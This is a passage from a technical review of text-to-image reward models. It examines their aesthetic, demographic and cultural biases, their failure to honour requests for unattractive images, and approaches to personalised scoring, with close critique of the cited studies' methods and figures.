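A human study provides better support for ICT-HP. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on different scorers, and ten people compared the results on 300 prompts. The version trained on ICT-HP beat the original model 67% of the time and beat the version trained on PickScore 71% of the time. ICT-HP was therefore a useful training reward, but its advantage over PickScore may have nothing to do with detail, since Ba and colleagues observed that PickScore added detail while distorting colours and style.

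### Brightness, colour and composition

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for biases in scorers used to train inpainting models, which fill in a missing part of a picture. They used a model to generate 16 versions of the missing part for each picture, then trained the model with DPO on pairs of the best- and worst-scored versions. They did this with nine scorers and two models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

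Training with HPSv2 led to bright light, vivid colours and busy, detailed compositions, while PickScore led to dim light, muted colours and simple compositions. Which scorer worked better depended on the model's existing style. HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant images too vibrant, but it improved the plainer images from FLUX.1 Fill. GPT-4's ratings on one benchmark are consistent with this. BrushNet scored 79.4 before training, 79.9 after training with HPSv2 and 82.7 after training with PickScore. For FLUX.1 Fill, the corresponding scores were 83.9, 84.7 and 84.2.

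Shen and colleagues inferred these biases from example images and didn't report measurements of brightness or saturation. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to choose images over several rounds of refinement, the results were oversaturated, not muted. Ba and colleagues found that PickScore increased detail and HPSv2 added little, the reverse of the inpainting result. These findings are too mixed to conclude that PickScore generally mutes colours. A scorer's effect on colour and detail may depend on the generator and the training method.

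Averaging the rankings of all nine scorers reduced the extremes. GPT-4 rated the resulting models 82.2 and 84.6, close to the best single scorer in both cases. This probably worked because HPSv2 and PickScore were biased in opposite directions.

Developers can also try to reduce such biases while training a scorer. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of the Arena scorer's training images and adding a little noise. If brighter images tend to win votes, these changes should weaken the link between brightness and winning. They may also make the scorer less sensitive to brightness even when the prompt asks for a dark picture.

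### Asking for an unattractive image

People sometimes want a picture that most viewers would find unpleasant, such as a film poster with harsh light or an ugly war scene. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether the scores reflect such requests.

They started with 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four visual qualities from a list of 12 that included lighting, colour, detail and emotion. They then looked up how an existing labelling guide described a bad result for each quality, and a large VLM, Qwen3-VL, rewrote the caption to ask for those bad results. Ten generators each made an ordinary image from the original caption and an unusual one from the rewritten caption.

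The reward models then scored both images against the rewritten prompt. In one example, the prompt specified poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality picture. HPSv3 gave the matching image 0.17 and the ordinary one 11.56.

Qwen3-VL also decided which image in each pair followed the rewritten prompt better, and Guo and colleagues removed ties. The table shows how well each scorer matched those decisions:

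| Scorer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| HPS | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% | 0.888 |

The accuracy column needs care because the right answers are very uneven. The paper also reports F1 scores, and together with the accuracies they imply that the unusual image was the right answer in roughly 90% to 93% of pairs. A program that always picked the unusual image would do about as well as CLIP without reading the prompt. (BLIP's two figures don't fit the same split, so one of them may be wrong.)

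AUROC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a scorer favours the unusual image more strongly in a pair where that image is the right answer than in a pair where it is the wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, however many pairs there are of each kind. The estimate is less precise than accuracy here because the unusual image is the wrong answer in only a few pairs, but CLIP and BLIP still score higher than every preference scorer. PickScore looks close to CLIP on accuracy but is clearly behind it on AUROC.

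HPSv3 does worse than guessing on both measures. An AUROC below 0.5 makes sense if HPSv3 mainly responds to attractiveness. When a generator ignored the request and made another attractive picture, that picture was often the wrong answer, but a score based mainly on attractiveness would penalize it little.

The reference answers come from a VLM, which could be wrong. In a check, its judgements agreed well with people's, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-5 matched 85.3% of the answers, but some of its mismatches arose because the researchers counted its ties as votes for the ordinary image. Small differences near the top of the table may therefore mean little, but errors in the answers couldn't plausibly explain a result as low as HPSv3's.

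A smaller test on emotions doesn't need a VLM to decide which image is correct. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, while trying to keep everything else the same. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 picked the matching face 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. HPSv2 picked it 70%, 64% and 88% of the time, and BLIP 96%, 79% and 95%. The happy face was always the unedited one, so HPSv3 may also have penalised traces of editing. But HPSv2 and BLIP usually chose correctly from the same images.

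### Why preference training has this effect

Guo and colleagues argue that the scorers can interpret the prompts but favour conventional beauty over following them. Their evidence is that CLIP and BLIP handle the same prompts without preference training. The argument is persuasive for the older scorers, which are built on CLIP or BLIP, though the CLIP tested was smaller than the one in PickScore and HPSv2.1. It is weaker for HPSv3, which is built on Qwen2-VL. Testing Qwen2-VL without preference training would show more directly what HPSv3's training changed.

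How the data was collected makes the explanation plausible. HPD v2's rule ranks an attractive image above a more faithful one, and HPSv3's annotators were told not to judge images only by how well they matched the prompt. Guo and colleagues accept that the scorers do what their developers intended, but object to that aim. They also point out that HPSv3's filter removes pairs on which annotators disagree, where unconventional tastes would show up.

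The cleaned prompts in HPD v2 may have added to the problem. Wu and colleagues told ChatGPT to remove words about light, sharpness and image quality. This would strip those words from requests for dim or blurry pictures, leaving few examples of people preferring a dim picture because they had asked for one.

PickScore and the first HPS, which learned only from users' choices about their own prompts, had the highest accuracy of the six preference scorers. This may be because a user who asks for a gloomy picture is likely to choose the gloomy one. The pattern is less clear with AUROC, where ImageReward does about as well as PickScore and better than HPS, so the source of the labels can't be the whole explanation.

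### Photographs and paintings

Generated images can look polished even when the prompt asks for flaws, so Guo and colleagues also tested real photographs. An AI agent searched a collection from a photography website for pictures with deliberate effects such as blur, grain and extreme exposure, and 2,928 remained after filtering. A language model wrote two captions for each picture, one that mentioned the effect and one that didn't. An image generator then made a clean image from the second caption.

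HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean image against the caption that asked for the effect. On average, it gave the clean image 5.90 points more. A gap that size predicts that over 99% of people would choose the clean image, if HPSv3's uncertainty estimates are ignored. The gap was about 8 points for deliberate blur and 13.2 for the look of damaged or ageing film. Language models chose the photographs and wrote the captions, so some examples may be poor, but a few bad captions could not explain an average gap this large.

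Guo and colleagues then scored about 10,000 paintings, using captions written by a vision-language model. The paintings averaged 5.86. Ranked alongside the 11 generators in HPSv3's benchmark, they would come tenth out of 12, between Hunyuan at 8.19 and Stable Diffusion 3 at 5.31. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

This comparison is much weaker than the others. The paintings and the generated images have different prompts, so their scores may not be comparable. HPSv3's real training images were mostly photographs, so it may also score paintings low because they are unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues reply that BLIP gave the paintings and their captions a near-perfect match score (0.996, compared with 0.086 for shuffled captions). That shows that the captions were accurate and that BLIP could recognise the content, but it doesn't show how HPSv3 handles paintings. A fairer test would generate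 images from the paintings' captions and ask people to compare them with the paintings.

### What happens to the generators

If a scorer penalises unusual images, training on it should make a generator less likely to produce them. Guo and colleagues checked this by scoring each generator's images against the original captions. Because HPSv3 favours ordinary images, a large drop in its score from the ordinary image to the unusual one suggests that the generator followed the unusual request.

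| Generator | HPSv3 score of unusual images | Drop from ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 9.07 | 3.17 |
| FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 12.78 | 1.11 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 7.71 | 4.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.54 | 5.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore | 10.68 | 2.78 |
| Nano Banana | 2.74 | 9.35 |

Training on HPSv2.1 and CLIP cut FLUX's drop by about two thirds. According to the VLM judge, this generator's unusual image followed the rewritten prompt better than its ordinary image in only about 36% of cases. The same combination of rewards raised FLUX's GenEval score in Xue and colleagues' experiments. Adding CLIP therefore protected the generator's ability to draw the right objects, but not to draw them in an unattractive way.

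The same generator was also poor at depicting negative emotions. After the training, BLIP's rating of how well the generator's faces matched the prompt fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for anger but rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for happiness.

The result for PickScore is less severe. The trained generator's unusual images were more attractive than the original generator's, but there was no sign that they followed the rewritten prompts less often. They still changed in the requested direction, but by less than the original generator's images did.

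A generator can have preference training and still follow unusual requests. FLUX.1 Krea also had this training, and it followed the unusual prompts best in its family. Its developers trained it towards their own taste, partly to avoid a typical AI look, and started from an earlier version of FLUX. Either difference could explain the result.

### Is a pleasing default enough?

One defence of the scorers is that most people want attractive pictures, so a generator should make them by default. Blur and bad lighting are usually faults, and a scorer that didn't penalise them could make ordinary results worse. A developer choosing one reward for millions of users might reasonably choose the one that suits the majority.

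Guo and colleagues reply that only one of their 12 qualities, clarity, could count as a purely technical fault, and that photographers use even blur to convey motion or emotion. The others, such as brightness, realism and mood, are matters of style. They also argue that the majority's taste shouldn't override what an individual explicitly asks for. If a generator keeps beautifying what people request, people may learn to ask for what it does well, which Guo and colleagues call "reversed alignment".

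They also suggest that developers may impose these preferences to protect their reputations. Their experiments provide no evidence about motives, and the labelling rules are enough to explain the scores. The argument about explicit requests doesn't depend on motives.

That argument is strong because a default only needs to apply when the prompt leaves something open. A sharp, well-lit picture is a sensible guess if someone asks for a street at night and says nothing about quality, but there is no need to guess if they ask for a blurred and underexposed one. Nano Banana shows that a model can do both, since it had by far the largest drop in the table and, according to Guo and colleagues, also makes excellent conventional images.

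How much this matters depends on how often people make such requests, which the study doesn't measure. If they are rare, a scorer could fail on nearly all of them with little effect on its overall accuracy. Developers could collect preference pairs for prompts that ask for dark, rough or unpleasant images, and tell annotators to put the request before their own taste. A scorer trained on these pairs could learn to reward blur only when the prompt asks for it. Tastes that people don't state in the prompt would still need something like a personalised scorer.

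## Do the scores favour some people and cultures in pictures?

A prompt for a photo of a doctor doesn't specify the doctor's race or gender. If a scorer scores White or male doctors higher, selection and training based on its scores will favour them even though the user didn't ask for that. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested for this in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026). They optimised images against each scorer to see whether the people in them changed, then scored matched pictures of different people.

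### Changes of race during optimisation

The first part used ReNO, which searches for starting noise that produces a high-scoring image. Each run searched for 100 steps with one scorer and one of three fast generators (SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo or a fast version of PixArt-α). The prompts named an occupation and a setting, but not race or gender.

Generators rarely produce a varied set of people from such prompts, so the researchers searched for noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor, and started ReNO from that noise. They classified the person's apparent race before and after ReNO by comparing the image's CLIP features with the average features of portraits of people who had reported their own race.

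They also ran a control that uses no learned preferences. It calculates a reward from the amount of fine detail in each 8 × 8 pixel block of the image. According to the main text, the control rewards detail, but the formula in the appendix penalises it. If the people in the images change race under this control, learned preferences can't be the cause.

This table shows the percentage of images in each group that became White:

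| Reward | Asian (147 images) | Black (461) | Latino (78) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 76.1 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 36.2 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 19.9 |
| Control | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 19.6 |

The averages count the three groups equally, although the groups differ greatly in size. Pooling all 686 images gives 88% for HPS, 79% for ImageReward, 35% for CLIP and 14% for the control. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are close to the control. PickScore still changed many people's apparent race, but in several directions. Only 51% of the Asian people still looked Asian, and 16% of the White people now looked Black.

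ImageReward also turned 39% of women into men and 10% of men into women, compared with 9% and 3% for the control.

### Can the classifier and the control be trusted?

In this experiment, CLIP helped find the starting noise, is one of the scorers tested, and classifies the results. HPS is also built on CLIP, so optimising for HPS could move an image's CLIP features towards the White average without an equally large visible change. This shift can't easily explain the result for ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, and the example images show obvious changes in skin tone and facial features. But the researchers don't report checking the classifier's labels against people's judgements.

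The makeup of the starting images is another reason for caution. The researchers aimed for equal groups, but the classifier labelled 1,114 of the 1,800 images White and only 78 Latino. Either the search for noise often failed, or the classifier labelled too many people White.

The starting noise was also unusual, because it took hundreds of search steps to find. Almost any further change might let the generator drift back to its usual output, which is mostly images of White people. The control measures this drift only if it changes the images as much as HPS does, which the paper doesn't show.

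Better evidence comes from using ReNO to minimise the HPS score instead of maximising it. Only 24% to 28% of the people in each non-White group then became White, compared with 86% to 93% when ReNO maximised the score. A general drift towards White people, unrelated to the score, would have appeared in both cases. HPS therefore probably pushes these images towards White people, even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

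### Sexualised images

For a separate test, Abdel Magid and colleagues wrote prompts for full-body photos of men and women, mostly doing ordinary things such as eating a pizza or holding a book. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. It also increased women's exposed skin 2.3 times as much as men's.

An image counted as sexualised if a classifier put it in any class above "neutral", including "low", so the 19 points include mild cases. This low threshold is less of a problem for the gap between men and women, because it applied to both.

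PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, may be part of the cause. Pick-a-Pic's users had no harmlessness rule like the one for ImageReward's annotators, and an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in it. But the rule didn't fully prevent the problem in ImageReward, which also sexualised women more than men on SD-Turbo.

### Scoring matched pictures

The second part of the study removes the generator and asks how scorers rate existing pictures. It uses three datasets of matched images, in which the people differ mainly in race or gender. For each scorer, dataset and prompt, the researchers fitted a regression:

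score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

They first rescaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1, so a β₂ of 0.5 would mean that the score differs by half a standard deviation when the person's gender changes. The last coefficient, β₃, allows the gender gap to differ between races.

On a dataset of faces, occupations accounted for an average of 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps. Scorers tended to give pictures of women higher scores for jobs held mostly by women in the United States, and pictures of men higher scores for jobs held mostly by men. The exceptions all favoured men, who scored higher for a substantial number of the jobs held mostly by women.

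A male nurse matches the prompt "a photo of a nurse" as well as a female one, so giving his picture a lower score is an error. But when a picture shows only a face, a scorer has little except stereotypes to link the person to a job. The score gaps were smaller in a dataset that also showed uniforms and workplaces, as most generated pictures of a nurse would.

The researchers also ranked the races within each matched set and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people first and Asian people last, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which uses the probability a VLM assigns to the image showing the text, ranked White people first for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. CLIP usually ranked Black people last.

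Ranks don't show how large the differences are. A group that always scores 0.01 points higher gets the same rank as one that always scores a full point higher. The matched pictures also differ in earrings, facial hair and backgrounds, so race and gender may not be the only causes of the gaps.

### Attractive faces

Attractiveness is another possible cause. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated. Two faces in each set were real photographs. Even between those two, which differed little in realism, people tended to rank the more attractive face higher. They did so whether asked to judge image quality or aesthetic preference, but the effect was stronger for aesthetic preference. However, people rated attractiveness after ranking the faces,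 so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

The researchers then edited 40 features of 100 photographs, one at a time, and measured how each edit correlated with the scores. Making a face more attractive had the strongest correlation of the 40 for all four scorers, at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. An edit could change more than the intended feature, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness in unedited photographs, at 0.35.

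ImageReward's scores had the weakest correlation with attractiveness, at 0.30. Its annotators' guidelines put the least weight on looks, which may partly explain this. Its strongest correlation was a negative one with narrow eyes, at −0.39. That might contribute to its low ranking of Asian faces, though neither study tested this.

Annotators chose which photographs of celebrities to label "attractive", so the label includes their own ideas about age, gender and race. A scorer that learns a similar taste could favour some groups without responding to race directly.

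### From preference labels to generators

In *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), Cai, Qiu and colleagues traced gender and ethnicity through preference datasets, the scorers trained on them, and video generators tuned with those scorers.

They began with pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPD v2, people preferred the image of the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the image of the woman for 11 of 18. The Pick-a-Pic result is weak evidence, since random choices would favour the woman for at least 11 of 18 activities 24% of the time.

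The paper also reports a preference for White people, who appear in 43% of the preferred images in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. But it doesn't give the share of all available images that showed White people. If that share was also about 40%, the annotators had no such preference.

For the scorers, Cai and colleagues generated pictures of men and women doing the same things and scored them against prompts that said only "person". They then tuned a video generator with each scorer, applied to individual frames. The first column below is the average gap in standard deviations, and the others are shares of the people in the videos:

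| Scorer | Men's score minus women's | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |

The gender balance of the videos shifted in the direction of each scorer's bias. HPSv2 favours men and made the videos even more male, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore slightly favour women and made them more balanced. A bias in the scorer can therefore offset one in the generator. Because HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 have opposite biases, a finding about "HPS" may not apply to both.

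The changes in the White share are small. The table, which converts the paper's figures to plain shares, shows a slight increase with HPSv2.1. The paper reports that HPSv2.1 reduced the overrepresentation of White people, but it measures each generator against a different baseline.

These observations alone don't prove that the labels caused the bias, because the scorers' training data differs in many ways. Cai and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an experiment with two datasets, both built from the same 2.94 million pairs of a man and a woman. They labelled the man as preferred in one dataset and the woman in the other, then trained a scorer on each and tuned the video generator with it. The videos showed 98% men with the first scorer and 65% with the second. Reversing the labels therefore changed the share of men in the videos, although real datasets are far less one-sided.

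The evidence on race is less consistent. On these generated scenes, HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 both scored White people slightly below the average for seven ethnic groups, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White people first. Differences in the pictures and prompts may explain the conflict. A scorer's racial bias on one set of images is therefore a poor predictor of its bias on another.

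### Effects on selection and training

Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that any system that uses these scorers to select images, train generators or choose data applies a demographically skewed filter. The scoring gaps support this, but the 89.2% figure doesn't show how strong the effect would be, because ReNO can follow the scorer's gradient to images that the generator would rarely make. Best-of-n selection can only choose among images the generator normally makes.

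Suppose half of a generator's images show men, scores follow bell curves, and HPSv2's gap of 0.60 standard deviations applies. By a rough calculation, the highest-scoring of 16 images would then show a man about 75% of the time, compared with about 46% using HPSv2.1's gap.

Training can have a much larger effect than the average gap suggests. HPSv2.1's gap was only a sixth as large as HPSv2's, but training with it changed the share of men in the videos by 29 points. Combining it with other rewards can also change the outcome. In a released video generator tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other rewards, the share of men rose from 88% to 92%.

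Mannering and colleagues used PickScore to fine-tune a model that generates still images of celebrity faces. The faces became younger and more feminine, and many non-White faces became White. The researchers measured these changes with a classifier trained to recognise age, race and gender instead of comparing CLIP features, so the result is independent evidence that training can change the race of generated faces. But they didn't compare PickScore with a control reward, and in the ReNO experiment PickScore's effect was close to the control's.

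One method corrects the scores afterwards by estimating how attractive a face is and subtracting the part of the score that depends on it. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction relies on another network's estimate of attractiveness, and nobody has shown that training with the corrected score produces a wider range of faces.

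### Cultural details

A picture can also look good but misrepresent a culture. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026) compared four scorers with human ratings from a Southeast Asian dataset. On 500 random pairs of images, all four did worse than guessing at picking the image with the higher human rating. VisionReward gave that image the higher score 46.6% of the time, UnifiedReward 44.2%, ImageReward 39.4% and HPSv2 38.4%.

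However, these ratings were averages across several categories rather than preferences. The dataset's evaluations of generated images cover correctness and naturalness for traditions, landmarks and food. The paper also doesn't report whether the two images in a pair shared a prompt. If they didn't, their scores may not be comparable, and the low agreement is weak evidence of how well the scorers compare two pictures of the same Thai festival.

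Still, the results for ImageReward and HPSv2 are too far below 50% to be due to chance, so something about the lower-rated images must have raised their scores. The researchers then used UnifiedReward to filter their training data because it was fast, even though it disagreed with the human ratings more than half the time.

For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 3,637 images from people who had grown up in the country each prompt was about. Raters considered both what the prompt said and what it implied. A picture of a Hindu wedding, for example, should usually include a sacred fire even if the prompt doesn't mention one. The images fell short of these expectations 44% of the time, and existing automatic measures correlated poorly with the ratings.

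Part of the problem may be that scorers learn to reward attractiveness over fit to the prompt. In this study, overall ratings correlated more strongly with how well the image fitted the prompt (0.68) than with image quality (0.45). HPD v2's instructions put attractive images first, so a scorer trained on that dataset could easily give a higher score to a beautiful wedding image that leaves out the fire. But the raters also agreed only modestly with each other (0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which limits how closely any score could match them.

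Plain CLIP similarity can also miss cultural problems. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias in image generators, people's quality ratings fell by 44% over repeated edits while the CLIP score rose slightly.

Training on cultural judgements seems to help. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a small VLM on pairs from *CulturalFrames* with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model chose the image that people rated as culturally better in 83.5% of pairs, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore and 72.5% for GPT-4o. Chang and Chen had removed about 9% of pairs because the ratings were too close. The training and test pairs came from the same benchmark, so the model's lead may be smaller for countries and customs outside it.

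## Can one score serve people who want different things?

Suppose 60% of people prefer vivid colours, 40% prefer muted ones, and everyone chooses accordingly. A scorer trained on their choices gives vivid images a higher score, and the Bradley-Terry model determines the gap:

gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

This prediction is correct, because sigmoid(0.41) is 60%. Using the score to decide what to make is a problem, though, because a generator that maximises it makes vivid images every time, and the same 40% of people always get the style they like less. The same would happen if only 51% of people preferred vivid images.

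Weaker optimisation only partly reduces this effect. Suppose a generator starts with equal shares of both styles and is trained with a KL penalty of weight β. Under the formula behind Diffusion-DPO, 60% of its images are vivid after training with β = 1, 84% with β = 0.25 and 98% with β = 0.1. Best-of-n selection also strongly favours the majority style, even when n is small. If only colour affects the score, the best of four images is vivid 94% of the time.

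If 60% of people prefer vivid colours and 40% prefer muted ones, a generator that knows nothing about its user does best by always choosing vivid colours. This pleases 60% of people, while a random mix of 60% vivid and 40% muted images would please 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. To do better, the generator needs information about the user.

### Disagreement and noise look the same

The same data could come from people who all agree. Suppose everyone prefers vivid colours, but 40% of the labels are wrong because people clicked carelessly or barely saw a difference. Vivid images again win 60% of the choices and the gap is again 0.41, but in this case a generator that always makes vivid images would suit everyone.

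Repeated choices by one person can show whether a split comes from taste or random errors. If it comes from taste, someone who chose the vivid image in one pair will choose the vivid image in the next. If it comes from random errors, two choices by the same person will match only 52% of the time. This test requires a dataset that records who made each choice, as Pick-a-Pic does. Filtering out disputed pairs, as Ma and colleagues did for HPDv3, removes both kinds of split without distinguishing them.

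### Separate scores for separate qualities

One response is to score aesthetics, detail and prompt adherence separately. MPS does this by taking the quality to be scored as a third input, alongside the prompt and the image. Zhang and colleagues describe each quality with a list of words. The aesthetics list includes "light", "color" and "tone", the detail list includes "face", "hands" and "texture", and the adherence list includes "quantity" and "position". The overall score uses all 20 words.

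CLIP first encodes the image, the prompt and the list. The network then estimates how relevant each word of the prompt is to the list and uses a mask to give irrelevant words zero weight in cross-attention. For the prompt "two boats on a pink river", the aesthetics score might depend mostly on "pink" and the adherence score on "two". A short prompt may have no relevant words, so the final step also uses a vector for the whole prompt.

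This table shows accuracy on pairs from the MHP dataset, in percent:

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Adherence | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| HPSv2 | 65.5 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
| MPS without the mask | 74.1 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 58.8 |
| MPS, one model per quality | 73.5 | 80.5 | 79.7 | 76.8 |
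| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

MPS has an advantage here because it was trained on the same dataset, and the older scorers give only one score for all four columns. Even so, the LAION predictor nearly matches it on aesthetics and CLIP nearly matches it on adherence, while its large gain is on detail. (The HPSv2 row may be a copying error, since the paper gives almost identical figures for the first HPS.) The mask greatly improves accuracy on the separate qualities but adds only 0.1 points to overall accuracy.

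Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, divide quality much more finely. Their scorer asks a vision-language model 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, covering things such as composition, faces and hands. They first fine-tuned the model on annotators' answers for about 41,000 images. The score adds up the weights of the questions answered "yes":

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆₁a₆₁, where a is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"

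The weights come from a logistic regression on 44,000 preference pairs, which is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model with the answers as inputs. They make the score easy to inspect. If two images differed only in the answer to a question about hands, and that question had a weight of 0.7, the predicted probability that people prefer the image with good hands would be sigmoid(0.7), or 67%.

VisionReward reached 81.7% accuracy on HPD v2, slightly below HPSv2's 83.3% and MPS's 83.5%. On 500 new pairs of images, with ties dropped, it reached 59.5% to PickScore's 57.6%, a difference within the sampling error. Answering explicit questions therefore sacrifices little accuracy but doesn't clearly improve it.

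### When does separation help?

Separate scores help when two people agree about each quality but weigh the qualities differently. Suppose image A scores 2 for looks and 0 for adherence to the prompt, while image B scores 0.5 for looks and 1 for adherence. Someone who gives looks 80% of the weight would value A at 1.6 and B at 0.6, and so prefer A. Someone who gives adherence 80% would value A at 0.4 and B at 0.9, and so prefer B.

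Neither scorer makes this adjustment by itself. VisionReward uses one set of weights for everyone. A developer could refit the weights to one user's choices without retraining the vision-language model, but reliably estimating 61 weights would take many choices.

Scoring each quality separately doesn't help if people disagree about what looks good. Someone who likes vivid colours and someone who likes muted ones may both give looks 80% of the weight, but MPS would give them the same aesthetics score for an image. Its training labels average three annotators' ratings for each quality, so each score still favours the majority's taste.

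Xu, Huang and colleagues avoid choosing between weightings when they train generators. They use a pair of images only if one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. Two people who agreed on the dimension scores would then agree on the better image, whatever positive weights they used. In an experiment with a video generator, about 28% of the pairs chosen by total score broke this rule. Training on the total score lowered prompt adherence from 1.733 to 1.697, while training with the rule raised it to 1.766. These measurements come from VisionReward itself, so they don't show that viewers would notice the difference.

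### Following a stated criterion

A user can also say what matters for a particular request. *DyCoRM* describes a model that compares two images on a criterion the user writes, such as readable text for a poster. If the user gives none, the model writes several based on the prompt and the two images, then compares the images on each one. It learned to write criteria from those that annotators wrote for similar pairs.

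Its accuracy was 69.7% with a single stated criterion, compared with 51.1% for HPSv3 and 58.8% for GPT-5. With several criteria, it reached 66.2%, compared with 48.8% for HPSv3. But the researchers added the criteria to HPSv3's prompt, a format it hadn't been trained on. They did the same with MPS instead of using its own input for qualities, and it scored 50.5% on single criteria. The comparison with GPT-5 is fairer because GPT-5 can follow such instructions.

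For overall preference, the benefit largely disappears outside the researchers' own benchmark. DyCoRM and HPSv3 were within 0.6 points of each other on the test sets of ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and HPDv3. Stating a criterion helps when the user has one in mind, but two users who both ask for "beautiful colours" get the same judgement. The dataset also keeps a label only if more than 70% of annotators agreed on it, which excludes the criteria on which people are most evenly divided.

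### Learning one person's taste

Personalised scorers use a person's earlier choices or ratings. Two recent ones are PIGReward, which Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) introduced in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, and PAMELA, from *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026). The table compares them with DyCoRM:

| Scorer | What the user provides | Accuracy | Best general scorer tested | Users tested |
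|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyCoRM | A criterion, or nothing | 69.7% | HPSv3, 51.1% | No individual users |
| PIGReward | Rankings of 5 to 15 sets of images | 84.9% | UnifiedReward, 67.9% | 75 |
| PAMELA | Ratings of about 15 images | 66.3% | HPSv3, 64.3% | 27 new users |

PIGReward uses one vision-language model to write an explanation for each of the user's past choices. A second uses the explanations to derive criteria for this user, grades both new images on each criterion and adds up the grades. Accuracy rose steadily as the number of past choices went from one to eight.

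The 17-point lead is less certain than it looks. PIGReward's test uses deliberately vague prompts, each with four images in different styles, and the researchers removed sets that seemed unlikely to divide people. The test may also have had only 53 comparisons, since the published accuracies match whole or half numbers of correct answers out of 53. If so, PIGReward was right on 45 and UnifiedReward on 36, and each accuracy has a sampling error of 5 or 6 points. On choices by Pick-a-Pic users, PIGReward reached 63.8% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for its backbone model, which was given the same users' histories but no special training.

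PAMELA predicts ratings instead. Maerten and colleagues collected 70,000 ratings of about 5,000 images from around 200 people, with about 15 people rating each image. The network learns a vector for each person in its training data, which represents their taste. It also takes in details such as age and gender. For a new user, the method averages the features of the 15 or so images they rated, giving more weight to those they liked:

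profile = sum of (rating × image features) / sum of ratings

It then finds the five people from training with the most similar profiles and blends their taste vectors to predict the new user's taste. This works only if some of those people resemble the new user.

PAMELA beat HPSv3 by 2 points for new users. Personalisation probably accounts for much of this gain, because without any user information PAMELA was only 0.2 points better than HPSv3 at predicting average ratings. But PAMELA also trained on ratings of similar images, and the study doesn't report how well the unpersonalised version predicts individual ratings.

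A more direct test uses pairs that two people ranked in opposite orders. A single score must be right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracy is 50%. PAMELA reached 61.4% for people in its training data and 55.2% for new users. It therefore detects some differences in taste, but still gets almost half of these pairs wrong for new users.

Some of the remaining errors come from noise. People rated images on a slider, and a tiny difference between two ratings may not reflect any preference. As Maerten and colleagues raised the minimum rating difference for including a pair, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3's accuracy rose too, so the close ratings had obscured a good deal of shared taste.

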